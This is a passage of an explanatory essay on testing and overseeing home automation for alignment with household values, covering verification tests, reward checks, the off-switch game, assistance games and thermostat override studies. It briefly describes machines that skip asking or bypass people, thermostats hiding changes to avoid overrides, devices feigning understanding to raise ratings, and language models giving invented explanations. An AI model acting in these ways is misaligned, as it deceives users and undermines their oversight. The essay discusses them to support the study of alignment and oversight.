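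| Price per kWh | Family's choice | Device must value a degree-hour | Needed in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | heat | above $0.27 | no |
| $0.50 | heat | above $0.67 | no |
| $1.00 | heat | above $1.33 | yes |
| $2.50 | stop | below $3.33 | yes |

A device that heats at $1.00 must also heat at $0.20 and $0.50, so the family needs to ask only about $1.00 and $2.50. A device that values a degree-hour at $1.50 rightly passes, because it does what the family wants at all four prices.

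The choice of questions matters more if electricity can cost any amount. If the family asks whether the device would heat at $1.00 and at $3.00, a yes to the first shows that its setting is above $1.33 per degree-hour, and a no to the second shows that it is below $4.00. A device set to the family's own value of $3.00 per degree-hour passes both tests, and the one shipped at $0.60 fails the first. But a device set to $1.40 also passes, then stops heating once electricity costs more than $1.05, and each skipped hour can leave the family up to $2.40 worse off. Asking about $2.15 and $2.35 instead would limit the loss to 20 cents an hour, which is equivalent to choosing an ε of $0.20.

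### Why two questions can be enough

Checking a known figure takes fewer questions than finding an unknown one. Suppose the device's price for a degree-hour is between $0 and $12.80. Finding it to within 10 cents by repeatedly halving the range takes seven questions, while checking that it is between $2.95 and $3.05 takes two, however wide the original range.

Brown and colleagues prove a more general result for a tester who knows her objective and can build any test environment. She can verify alignment to within a chosen ε with two queries, however many situations are possible. Her finding then holds in every environment where the possible situations and her objective are the same, even if the available actions and their effects differ. A known method for learning an unknown objective needs more queries as the number of situations grows.

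The proof uses the fact that similar scores lead to similarly good behaviour. If the device's score differs from the person's by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every situation, the device is aligned to within ε. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9 and the person will tolerate a total loss of $1, this guarantee requires the two scores to agree to within 5 cents in every situation.

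Each of the two queries requires the device's complete policy in a specially built environment, meaning what it would do in every situation there. This is much more than the answer to a question about a cold evening. A manufacturer with a good simulator might come close to obtaining such a policy, but a householder could not.

Short tests also exist for single environments. In one such environment, a robot crosses a grid of squares and gains 50 points for reaching its goal, but loses 1 for each ordinary square and 50 for water. Two preference questions are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions. The first is whether it would rather reach the goal than visit more ordinary squares, and the second is whether it would rather visit ordinary squares than water.

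### Devices that reveal only their actions

A tester may be able to observe only whether a finished heating policy heats at a given temperature and price. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such observations can verify exact alignment, because a device that sometimes acts at random may happen to act correctly whenever somebody checks. For example, a thermostat that wrongly skips heating on 5% of cold evenings would pass a test on ten cold evenings about 60% of the time.

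The researchers therefore compared three rules of thumb for choosing which situations to test. The first was to choose situations where the best action is much better than the average one, which led to many redundant questions. The second was to choose situations from the sequences of events that would best teach someone the objective, and its accuracy was nearly perfect in simulated grids. The third was based on the conditions left after discarding redundant ones. It needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots.

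The person may not know her weights either, and few parents could say that a degree-hour is worth $3.00 to them. A program can instead ask her to choose between pairs of outcomes, then use her choices to estimate her weights and build a test. In a driving simulation with an artificial "person" whose true objective the researchers knew, the best tests classified every objective correctly, and one of them used only six questions. An initial pilot with real people's choices produced a test that was 72% accurate, and a home device would need a much more accurate one.

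### Ranking whole evenings

Many people would find it easier to say which of two evenings they prefer than to put a price on a degree-hour. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) includes such comparisons among eight checks on a reward function. If people agree that one course of events is better than another, the reward function should rank them the same way. Another check finds the level of risk at which the reward function scores a gamble and a safe option equally, and compares it with the risk people would accept.

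Suppose skipping the heating on a freezing night saves $4 but could burst a pipe. If the objective counts a burst pipe as a $200 loss, the device will take any risk below 2%. If the repair would cost the owner $5,000, the saving justifies only a risk below 0.08%. This arithmetic reveals the problem before the device is switched on, whereas a winter's trial could easily pass without a burst pipe.

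Knox and colleagues applied their checks to rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars. Most of the rewards, and often all of them, failed the tests in the first three checks. Two of those checks are described above, and the remaining one looks for rewards that encourage a particular way of driving instead of measuring the result. For example, a penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly had a reward of this kind.

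Muslimani and colleagues turn comparisons of this kind into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several courses of events, the reward ranks the same ones, and a program compares the two rankings pair by pair:

coefficient = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

- P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order.
- Q is the number they put in opposite orders.
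- X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward.
- Y is the number that tie only for the person.

A coefficient of 1 means the person's ranking and the reward's ranking agree completely, and −1 means they disagree completely. In one example, a car's reward is 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, though most people would rather leave it parked. Counting this risky drive as a fourth option gives six pairs, and the two rankings match on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. The indifference check reveals the same flaw, since the reward ranks driving above parking at any crash risk below one in six.

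Ties can reveal a missing term. If the score has no term for the computer, two evenings that differ only in a lost letter get the same score, although the owner clearly prefers one of them. With one such tie and five pairs in agreement, the coefficient falls to 0.91.

The coefficient also depends on which evenings people rank. Suppose the family compares skipping zero, one or two hours of heating. The family, at $0.20 per kWh, and the device, at $0.60, both prefer to skip as little as possible, so the coefficient is 1. If the device's figure is $1.00 instead, it prefers to skip as much as possible, and the coefficient is −1. Muslimani and colleagues therefore advise ranking courses of events that show clearly different behaviour, which they obtain from controllers partly trained on different rewards.

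In a 2025 study, 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of rewards for a small simulated world in which an agent must find food and water. They picked the reward that trained better controllers 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The study used the task's true score in place of an expert to produce the ranking behind the coefficient, so that ranking was less noisy than any a household could supply.

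Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners the harder job of choosing eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better landing in each. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change of weights, and five did not. Controllers trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second. With so few people, each average has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with the coefficient, participants changed the weights an average of 44 times.

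The coefficient's reliability also depends on the number of comparisons. In the food-and-water world, 12 ranked sequences gave much the same coefficients as 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that, in a racing game, the coefficient predicted success reliably only once the set of preferences was large enough. Its main experiments collected ten preferences a round for at most four rounds, which was probably too few for the coefficient to help. A heating score with two terms should need fewer comparisons than a score for a racing game, but a score for the whole house could need more than a family is willing to make.

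### Distances between objectives

Engineers can also compare two written objectives directly, using distances such as EPIC and STARC. These first put both objectives in a standard form, which removes differences that don't affect the device's actions. For example, an objective whose score is always twice another's leads to the same actions, but subtracting one score from the other would make the two look very different.

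One harmless difference is a bonus that cancels out. Suppose a designer speeds up training by adding a point whenever a room warms by a degree and subtracting one whenever it cools by a degree. Over an evening, the total bonus depends only on the first and last temperatures. If the points are suitably adjusted for the discount factor, they don't change which plan is best over an unlimited period. Such bonuses don't affect the coefficient either, as long as the courses of events in each pair begin under the same conditions.

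EPIC then calculates the correlation, ρ, between the two standardised scores over a sample of possible events. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent objectives to 1 for opposite ones. STARC is a family of distances designed so that a small distance also limits how much worse off someone could be if the device optimised the wrong objective.

The sample also affects the result here. Suppose the family values a degree-hour at $3.00 and the device values it at $0.60, and that degree-hours and dollars vary independently. For simplicity, this example omits the standardising step. If degree-hours and dollars vary by equal amounts, the correlation is 0.76 and the distance is 0.35. If degree-hours vary only a tenth as much as dollars, as they might in a sample of mild evenings, the distance falls to 0.12, although neither objective has changed.

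Muslimani and colleagues stress a more basic limitation, which is that these distances need a correct objective to compare against. No household has one written down. A distance is more useful to a manufacturer that already trusts an objective and wants to know whether a software update has changed it.

### Checking rules against stated properties

A thermostat that follows fixed rules has no weights to ask about, but a program can check its rules through a method called model checking. Someone first states a property that should always hold, such as "if anyone is home and the bedroom is below 18 °C, the heating is on". The program then lists every combination of conditions possible in the house, follows every change the rules and the residents can cause, and reports any sequence of changes that breaks the property.

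Suppose one rule turns the heating off after two hours without motion. The program needs to track four yes-or-no facts, which give 16 combinations: whether anyone is home, whether anything has moved in the past two hours, whether the bedroom is below 18 °C and whether the heating is on. The program soon finds the path that breaks the property: a resident falls asleep, two hours pass, the heating goes off and the bedroom cools below 18 °C. A live trial would reveal this failure only if someone lay still for long enough on a cold night.

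The check can also find rules that are harmless alone but cause trouble together. Suppose one rule starts the car charger at midnight, and another cuts power to the study whenever the house draws more than 3.5 kW. The heat pump and the computer in the study together draw 2.3 kW, so the computer stays on. When the charger starts, the total reaches 3.8 kW and the second rule cuts the computer's power.

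Two tools apply this approach to smart homes. Soteria builds its model from the code of smart-home apps and checks the apps individually and in combination. AutoTap takes properties that users state and writes or repairs rules so that those properties hold.

The check gives a strong guarantee, but only for the properties someone has stated. If nobody states that the computer must stay on, rules that switch it off will still pass. The model must also match the house. If it assumes the motion sensor covers every room, rules that fail in a room the sensor doesn't cover will still pass. A yes-or-no property also can't show whether a trade-off is right. "Never let the bedroom fall below 18 °C" holds whether the device values a degree-hour at $0.60 or $3.00, provided it has that limit.

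### Goals based on a wrong prediction

All these methods compare the device with something the person has said. But Mechergui and Sreedharan think people often ask for the wrong thing because they wrongly predict what the machine will do. Asking "Is that all you want?" doesn't help, because nobody thinks to specify that tea should contain water. A question about one particular fact, such as "Would you mind if the tea was not made with water?", is much easier to answer.

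One proposed algorithm uses the person's own plan as a clue, even if the machine can't carry it out. Suppose a car's owner asks the charger to fill the battery by seven, and adds that she expects it to charge slowly all night. She wrongly believes that slow charging always leaves enough power for everything else.

1. The algorithm simulates her plan according to her beliefs. The plan ends with the car full, the house warm and the computer still running. Her true goal includes the full car and may include any of the other facts.
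2. If the device can bring about all three, it does so without asking anything.
3. If it can't, it asks about one fact at a time, for instance whether she would mind if the computer went off. It estimates which questions will do most to settle whether her goal is possible. A fact is more likely to be part of the goal if it explains an otherwise wasteful step in her plan, as wanting good tea explains a plan to fetch a ladder and reach the better leaves.
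4. It stops when it finds a plan that satisfies everything she has confirmed and everything it hasn't asked about. It also stops if she confirms something it can't achieve.

In the tea example, the algorithm asked an average of 4.2 questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried it on 25 standard planning problems, and in 13 of them it found a satisfactory plan without asking any questions. In one of the hardest problems, it asked roughly 29 of the 55 possible questions. It saved few questions in problems about stacking blocks.

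These results come from simulated users who always answered correctly. The researchers created each user's false beliefs by randomly deleting parts of the correct task description, and gave those beliefs to the algorithm. A real charger would first have to find out what its owner wrongly believes about it. The method also treats goals as lists of true-or-false facts, so it could discover that the computer matters but not whether keeping it on is worth 9 cents or $20.

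### Feeling aligned and being aligned

A manufacturer might prefer to ask customers whether the device acts on their values. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for this, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale. The researchers gathered 1,429 statements from earlier questionnaires and removed the redundant or irrelevant ones, which left 274. Seven experts rated these statements. About 600 people then watched or read about an AI system and rated it using the best 106 statements.

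The final scale has 13 statements in two groups. Eight concern whether the system seems to understand the user, such as "can put itself in my shoes". Five concern whether its actions reflect what the user wants, such as "led me away from what I wanted", with the scoring reversed. People rate each statement from 1 to 5, and the overall score is the mean of the two group averages. The scale also has a six-statement version.

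Hegemann and colleagues checked that the scale could distinguish good behaviour from bad. One comparison showed a self-driving car turning left either carefully or riskily. Another showed a travel assistant planning a budget trip either to London, England, or mistakenly to London, Ontario. Participants rated actions higher for the better behaviour, by 0.8 standard deviations for the car and nearly 1 for the assistant. Their ratings of understanding differed less, by 0.2 and 0.5. The participants, who were in the United States and Britain, judged videos and texts instead of using the systems, so it is not yet clear how well the scale works after someone has used a real device for months.

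The scale measures how aligned a device seems, which depends on the behaviour people have seen. After a year of cheap electricity, the family with the newborn might give the device set to $0.60 top marks, although it would leave the baby cold on the first expensive evening. A device set to $3.00 might get poor marks for turning the heating off at $2.50 if the family felt the cold but didn't know the price, even though they would have made the same choice if they had known.

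A device could also raise its ratings by changing what it says. For example, it might say "I know how much the baby's comfort matters to you" just before turning the heating off. Hegemann and colleagues suggest that future work could use the scale to train AI systems, but warn that such a system may learn to appear understanding without being so. They recommend pairing the ratings with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression.

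### Where advance testing runs out

An advance test can't cover a feature that nobody has thought to include. If a relative moves in with a breathing machine that runs on mains electricity, keeping the machine powered matters more than everything in the heating test, but a device that passed the test may have no term for this in its objective. The two-query theorem covers new actions and new consequences but not new kinds of situation, so it doesn't help here. The 2026 study of the coefficient was also based on the assumption that the eight features participants could weight were enough to describe a good landing.

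Users' preferences may also be too unsettled to test an objective against. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) asked 21 people to define respectful behaviour for an agent picking apples near its neighbours' orchards, and nine to judge ethical decisions by self-driving cars. Their definitions varied widely. The researchers note that people may not have a clear definition in advance, and that the importance of a feature can change with context. Their system therefore lets people revise their judgements and suggests things they may have overlooked, such as whether the agent helps to pick up garbage. Judgements developed this way should be a better target for a test than a person's first answers.

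Occasional slips are easier to handle. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case, a smooth version of their coefficient leads to the same best reward whether or not some answers are wrong, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. But if the baby grows up and the family's price for a degree-hour falls from $3.00 to $1.00, the old answers aren't slips, because they were right when the family gave them. A device that passed the old test now heats too much whenever electricity costs between $0.75 and $2.25.

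An assistant built on a language model is even harder to test, because it has no written weights and may not act on any single objective. Asking it for its preferences reveals little about how it will act. As described earlier, two models stated a charging deadline correctly and then set a start time that missed it. The tester has to observe the assistant's actions instead, which can support a statistical claim but not a proof. If the assistant makes no mistakes on 300 simulated evenings picked at random, the tester can be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than 1% of evenings like those.

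Even that figure may not hold for the evenings that matter. If three evenings in 150 have an electricity price between $0.45 and $2.25, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. If the device chooses correctly on all six, the tester can rule out, with the same confidence, only an error rate above about 39% on such evenings. The tester would learn far more about them by drawing all 300 evenings from that price range.

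## Overriding, asking and explaining while the device runs

People can catch a mismatch that testing missed by vetoing an action beforehand or reversing it afterwards, provided they know what the device is doing. If the controller announced that it was about to cut the power to the relative's breathing machine, somebody in the house would stop it, even if no test had covered the machine. But every question, reversal and explanation takes some of people's attention, and saving attention is much of the reason for having an automatic device.

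### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine acting for a person gains by letting her stop it. The machine can act at once, propose the action and wait for her answer, or switch itself off for a payoff of zero. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the machine off.

Suppose a heating controller could cut the heating for the evening. It estimates a 90% chance that the household would be glad of the saving, making the cut worth a net $2 to them. There is a 10% chance that the cold matters far more, perhaps because someone is ill, and the cut leaves them $10 worse off.

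- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × $2 − 0.1 × $10 = $0.80 on average.
- Asking first is worth 0.9 × $2 = $1.80 if they always answer correctly, because they veto the harmful cuts.

Asking gains $1.00, so it is worthwhile if the interruption costs the household less than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses what is better for her, then, ignoring the cost of the interruption, waiting for her decision is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to both benefit and harm from acting.

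They also give a formula for a machine whose beliefs about the benefit follow a normal distribution:

gain from asking = σ² · s − |μ| · c

- μ is the benefit the machine expects, and σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, a measure of its doubt.
- s is how quickly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its benefit to her, averaged over those beliefs.
- c is the chance that her answer goes against the machine's best guess.

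The first term is what the machine gains because her answers are related to her interests, and the second is what it would lose if they weren't. If she never errs and the machine expects a benefit of $1, asking gains 8 cents when σ is $1 and 40 cents when σ is $2. If interrupting her costs 25 cents, the machine should ask only when σ is $2.

### Wrong answers and silence

The table shows the heating example with one thing changed at a time. "Asleep" means nobody answers on half the evenings, whether or not the cut would do harm.

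| Household's answers | Value of asking | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | $1.80 | $1.00 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | $1.52 | $0.72 |
| Wrong 40% of the time | $0.68 | −$0.12 |
| Asleep, silence counts as yes | $1.30 | $0.50 |
| Asleep, silence counts as no | $0.90 | $0.10 |
| Always yes, without understanding | $0.80 | none |

Asking is no longer worthwhile once the household errs more than about 36% of the time. People probably err less when more is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use a model in which the household's chance of allowing an action with benefit U is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means more mistakes. If β is $2, the household wrongly refuses a $2 saving 27% of the time but allows a $10 harm less than 1% of the time, and asking is still worth $1.31.

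Counting silence as yes looks better than counting it as no only because the example assumes that whether people are asleep is unrelated to whether the action would harm them. If nobody ever answers on the evenings when someone is ill, counting silence as yes prevents none of the harm, so asking achieves nothing. A safer rule depends on whether people can undo the action. The controller can turn the heating back on in a minute, so silence may count as yes to turning it off. A half-written letter may be impossible to recover, so the computer should stay on until someone agrees to shut it down.

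An answer from someone who doesn't understand the question provides no information, even if it comes promptly. A user might say yes to "Enter eco mode?" because she thinks it dims the display. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the child's judgement is poor.

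The argument for waiting also fails if the machine is certain, meaning that it assigns all its probability to a single value for the action. A controller certain that the cut is worth $2 can get at most $2 by asking. If there is a 5% chance that the household wrongly refuses, asking is worth $1.90, so cutting the heating without asking scores higher under the objective. The calculation is the same if the controller is wrong and the cut really costs the household $10. The device that shipped with a price of $0.60 per degree-hour has this problem because its objective treats that figure as certain. Its override button works because a designer put it there, and the objective gives the button no value.

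In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its doubt matched its evidence. More doubt made it easier to stop but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance between the machine's uncertainty and the person's irrationality. The model leaves out every source of information except the person's answer. A real machine with another source might serve its own objective better by bypassing the person, gathering the information and then deciding.

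For heating, letting the household reverse a cut can work better than asking first. Suppose the controller cuts the heating without asking, and a household that objects restores it soon enough to limit the harm to $1. The cut is then worth 0.9 × $2 − 0.1 × $1 = $1.70 on average, and it interrupts people on only one evening in ten, while asking would interrupt them every evening. If each interruption costs 25 cents, relying on the override is worth about $1.68 and asking is worth $1.55. An override can't protect the letter or the breathing machine, because the harm comes before anyone can respond.

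### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a one-move example of an *assistance game*. In these games, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share one score, which depends on what the person wants. Only she knows this at the start, so the machine has to infer it from her actions. Meanwhile, it chooses actions that do well on average across the goals she might have.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts assistance games with training a machine on human approval, a common method for chatbots that can reward the machine for fooling people. A thermostat trained to minimise overrides could similarly score well by making its changes hard to notice. In an assistance game, hiding changes does not in itself raise the score, because the score depends on whether the people are actually comfortable.

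Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft. The player can see a blueprint of a house, but the assistant can't. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them adds a point, and each wrong one subtracts a point.

A standard reinforcement-learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict the blueprint and the player's next moves, and a separate search program to compare sequences of actions using those predictions.

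With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and cut the player's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. After it had built some walls too high, a player broke one of the extra blocks and it removed the others.

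A home is much harder for an assistant than Minecraft, where the player has one fixed goal, is always present and can undo a wrong block with one move. A household has several people whose wishes differ and change, and some of them are asleep or out. The Minecraft assistant could also learn from a collection of finished houses, with the correct score for every block, but there is no similar collection of what families want from their heating.

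To make training easier in the experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding an assistant only for its own correct blocks. They note that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting and acting in their place. A manufacturer that credits a thermostat only with the savings the thermostat makes itself would create a similar incentive.

### Overrides and the missing savings

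Ordinary thermostats already allow overrides, and people use them often. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) analysed two experiments in which 1,385 Californian households volunteered for a smart thermostat and a random draw decided which of them would be offered one free. Engineering estimates of the savings were 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas.

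Over 18 months, the thermostats lowered electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.7%, but neither effect was statistically significant. The gas result rules out the predicted saving, but the electricity result is consistent with a saving of 1.3% because its margin of error is about 4% in either direction.

Brandon and colleagues also had records of thermostat use from 372 of the households, from July 2012 to January 2013. On average, people overrode the schedule nearly 1.7 times a day, usually choosing a setting that used more energy. When the researchers compared only the households that chose efficient settings with the control group, they did find the predicted savings. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, since the households chose their own settings.

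The engineers predicted wrongly because they assumed people would leave the schedule alone. The experiments measured energy use but not comfort, so the results don't show whether the overrides were a failure. A family that gave up a small saving to be warm at breakfast may have corrected a schedule that didn't suit them.

Measured override rates during demand-response events vary widely. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* found that users overrode 35% of events in data that ecobee customers donated. In a pilot described in *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021), participants opted out of 13% of summer events and 6% of winter ones. ecobee's own page, *grid resiliency*, claims about 90% participation in one test event in July. Programmes differ in how far they change the temperature and for how long, so no single rate describes how people respond to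 remote control.

Sacramento's municipal utility lets customers override any event. Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty report in *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* that four-hour events in 2024 reduced demand by an average of 1.32 kW per home in the best hour and 0.34 kW in the worst. The reduction shrank partly because customers overrode the events and partly because houses had warmed up to the new setting. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* warns that ignoring overrides could greatly overstate what such programmes are worth to the grid.

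### Preference, impulse or misunderstanding

An override shows what someone did at one moment, but the reason can be hard to identify. A Northeastern University thesis, *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, analysed 1,400 homes with a single occupant. People took a median of 15 minutes to respond to an 8 °F (4.4 °C) change in the set point, and 30 minutes to respond to a 2 °F change. The faster response to the larger change suggests that they were reacting to its size, not just cancelling anything unfamiliar. But a house that cools by 1 °C an hour, like the one in the earlier example, is only 0.25 °C cooler after 15 minutes. Some people may therefore have reacted to the number on the display, or to the heating going quiet, before they felt much difference.

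Users may also override a device on impulse. Someone who joined a programme to save money might cancel an event because she has just come in cold, then regret it when the bill arrives. Other overrides may come from a misunderstanding. A user might set the dial to 28 °C because she thinks the room will warm faster, or restart the heating because she thinks it has broken.

It is no clearer what it means when a user leaves an event alone, as a Canadian experiment shows. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) studied about 600 households in three programmes over 17 months. Every household could earn 1 to 6 Canadian dollars by using less electricity during a three-hour event.

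| Programme | What happened during an event | Fall in electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Central | The utility reduced the household's use unless someone cancelled | 26.3% |
| Tech | The household could turn the same kinds of device down with an app | 4.8% |
| Manual | The household had to turn things down by hand | 5.3% |

The researchers randomly chose which programme to offer each household, so a large difference in tastes between the groups is unlikely to explain the results. Most people apparently went along with the default. In the Central programme, a utility could take their inaction as proof that they didn't mind the reduction, whereas in the Tech programme it would suggest that they weren't willing to reduce their use for the money. Roughly doubling the reward for a large reduction made no detectable difference, which fits Bailey and colleagues' view that time, effort and attention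 were the main obstacles.

A controller can obey an override without first determining the reason for it. In the heating example, restoring the heat by mistake loses a $2 saving, while wrongly refusing costs the household $10, so the controller should obey unless it estimates a probability above 83% that the override is a mistake. Changing its long-term estimates is a separate decision that can wait. It could ask the next morning, when nobody is cold and the cost is on the screen, whether the household would want the same again. This would help it avoid treating one chilly evening or a guest's visit as a lasting preference.

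### Telling a deliberate action from a fault

A resident who finds the heating off first needs to know whether the device is working. The message "Eco mode active" gives her little information. A more useful message would be: "Heating paused until 8 p.m. at your electricity company's request. The living room should stay above 18 °C. Press Up to cancel and lose tonight's $2 reward."

From this message, she can tell that the action was deliberate and which principal asked for it, and she has two predictions to check. If the room falls to 16 °C, or the heating is still off at half past eight, something has gone wrong and a repair visit may be worth the money. The Colorado customer who paid $99 for a technician to turn on her air conditioner had no such message. Including the price of cancelling matters too, because if she didn't know it, her override wouldn't show whether she would give up $2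 to be warm.

A message can also expose a mismatch when the device is working perfectly. If a computer shuts down during a ten-hour video job and reports "Computer shut down because no important work was running", the owner can see that the objective left out the job. This works only if the stated reason comes from the comparison the controller actually made. A language model that writes a plausible reason afterwards could hide the mistake, and a warning about lost rewards that contradicts the utility's policy is worse than no explanation.

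Some designers want devices to go further and reveal the conflicts built into them. For *Dramatic Things* (2025), Cila, Lupetti and colleagues asked professional actors to play smart products and the person living with them. In one scenario, set on a hot day, closing the window shades would reduce glare on the television and keep the room cool. But the plants need sunlight, and after a recent break-in nearby, it would be safer to leave the shades open so that people outside could see someone was home.

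The researchers argue that manufacturers should stop promising harmony and practise what they call value transparency. Manufacturers would disclose which values a product's designers considered and how well the product serves them, both before purchase and after installation. For example, the heating controller's box could state that the controller treats one degree-hour of cold as equivalent to spending 60 cents. The family with the newborn might then notice the problem before buying it.

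The actors also suggested that a product could remind people of their commitments and the consequences of breaking them. A flowerpot's app might explain that the plant will suffer if the shades stay closed, instead of just displaying a request to open them. Cila and colleagues think such explanations would help people make informed decisions when an immediate wish, such as warming up, conflicts with a longer-term one, such as saving money.

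But this can be tiring. In the enactments, moving plants, adjusting curtains and weighing up requests turned small matters into conscious choices, and the actors felt less at home. That is a good reason to state the main trade-offs once, during installation, and then explain only actions that depart from the usual routine. The evidence for the proposal is thin because it comes from actors in a short session, which the researchers acknowledge differs from studying real residents. It can suggest what to build but doesn't show that households would read the messages or make better choices because of them.

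### Legal rights to override

A household's power to override usually depends on the manufacturer's design and the utility's terms, both of which can change. Great Britain made the ability to override a legal requirement for one kind of device, the home electric vehicle charger. The main part of the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021, which took effect in June 2022, required new home chargers to come with a default schedule that avoids peak hours. Owners had to be able to change or override that schedule, and to override any demand-response control. The rules also required a random delay of up to ten minutes, which owners could cancel, so that chargers wouldn't all start together.

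This keeps the benefit of a helpful default, which most people will leave alone, while letting a driver override it if they have to leave for the hospital at eight in the evening. Car charging is an easy case because most cars can charge a few hours later without harm to anyone. Heating and cooling are harder because cancelling an event usually adds to demand at the worst time.

Ohio's House Bill 427 would authorise voluntary programmes in which utilities adjust household equipment. The bill was in a House committee in March 2026 (Rogers, 2026, *Kim Georgeton Joins In HB 427 Opposition*) and was still a proposal on 10 July (O'Neill, 2026, *Utility Companies Want To Take Control Of Your Home's Smart Thermostat*). The legislative session ends in December (WVXU, 2026, *After Gov. DeWine’s veto, what’s next for submetering in Ohio?*), and bills that haven't passed by then lapse.

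John Marra, a village mayor who opposes the bill, says that customers could override an event but would be barred from the programme if they did so too often. He thinks that the threat of losing a rebate of $25 to $50 turns a voluntary scheme into "coerced compliance". The phrase seems too strong for most households, since a family that leaves the programme is no worse off than if it had never joined. His objection is stronger for a family that needs the $50 to pay its bill. If Marra is right, the bill would not protect customers' place in the programme when they override events. The British rules did not need to cover this because they govern the charger itself.

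Guaranteed overrides may also attract customers. In a survey covered by Utility Dive, 29% of would-be participants in demand response worried about someone else controlling their thermostat. A programme that lets every customer override it might therefore enrol more homes, and reduce total demand more, than one that locks their thermostats.

### When everyone can cancel

In the off-switch game, which has only one person, the veto is valuable because it provides information about that person's utility. During a shortage, a resident who vetoes the device's action may gain $3 worth of comfort while adding $5 to her neighbours' expected losses from a blackout. Although her veto reflects what she wants, it is a poor guide to what is best for everyone on the line.

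A utility can allow for a steady override rate by enrolling more homes, so the main difficulty is a rate that changes. Suppose the utility needs 20 MW, each home that stays in the event saves 0.9 kW, and 35% of homes usually cancel. It then needs to enroll about 34,200 homes. But if 60% cancel on the worst evening of the year, the reduction falls to about 12 MW. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat*, based on about 5,000 American households, lists indoor and outdoor temperature among the factors that influence overrides. Cancellations could well rise across many homes at once on an extreme evening, because every home faces the same weather.

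Voluntary programmes can still help in a crisis. O'Neill cites a Washington Post report that in September 2023, Texas utilities prevented blackouts by making small adjustments to customers' air conditioning, which one volunteer hardly noticed. It is difficult to check whether there would have been blackouts without the adjustments, but the report suggests that small changes in many homes can be useful without being harsh.

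A utility can also make the reduction more dependable without a lock. In Sacramento's four-hour events, some homes began the event later than others, so that fresh reductions replaced those wearing off. This raised the average reduction in the worst hour from 0.34 to 0.48 kW per home, but lowered the average over the whole event from 0.70 to 0.54 kW.

Another approach is to charge for cancelling. Some Sacramento customers paid an extra 50 cents per kWh during events and got a discount of 2 cents at most other times in the summer. They reduced their use by 0.98 kW on average, compared with 0.74 kW for the other customers. Liddell and colleagues caution that the utility mostly recruited customers whose bills the tariff was likely to lower, so the difference may be due to who was recruited rather than the price. The family with the newborn would readily pay the surcharge, which is the right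 result if they can afford it.

If these measures aren't enough, a brief lock is still better than a blackout, and a minimum-comfort floor would make the lock much less dangerous. In the earlier three-hour example, the house reached 18 °C after two hours, so a lock that ends at 18 °C would give up the last of the three kilowatt-hours, or nothing if the utility had pre-heated the house to 21 °C. A draughty house would reach the floor sooner and contribute less, which is fair to the people inside, but the utility couldn't rely on the same contribution from every home. Other rooms could still fall below the floor, because the sensor measures only the room it is in.

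If 5% of homes had a medical exemption, the utility would lose about 5% of the reduction in power use, far less than it loses when a third of homes override. But people would have to tell the utility something about their health, and some would rather not. Others would claim an exemption they don't need, and demanding a doctor's letter would deter some who do need one. Someone who falls ill on the afternoon of the emergency won't be on any list, so the thermostat also needs a button that ends the lock immediately for a medical reason and lets the utility check the claim later.
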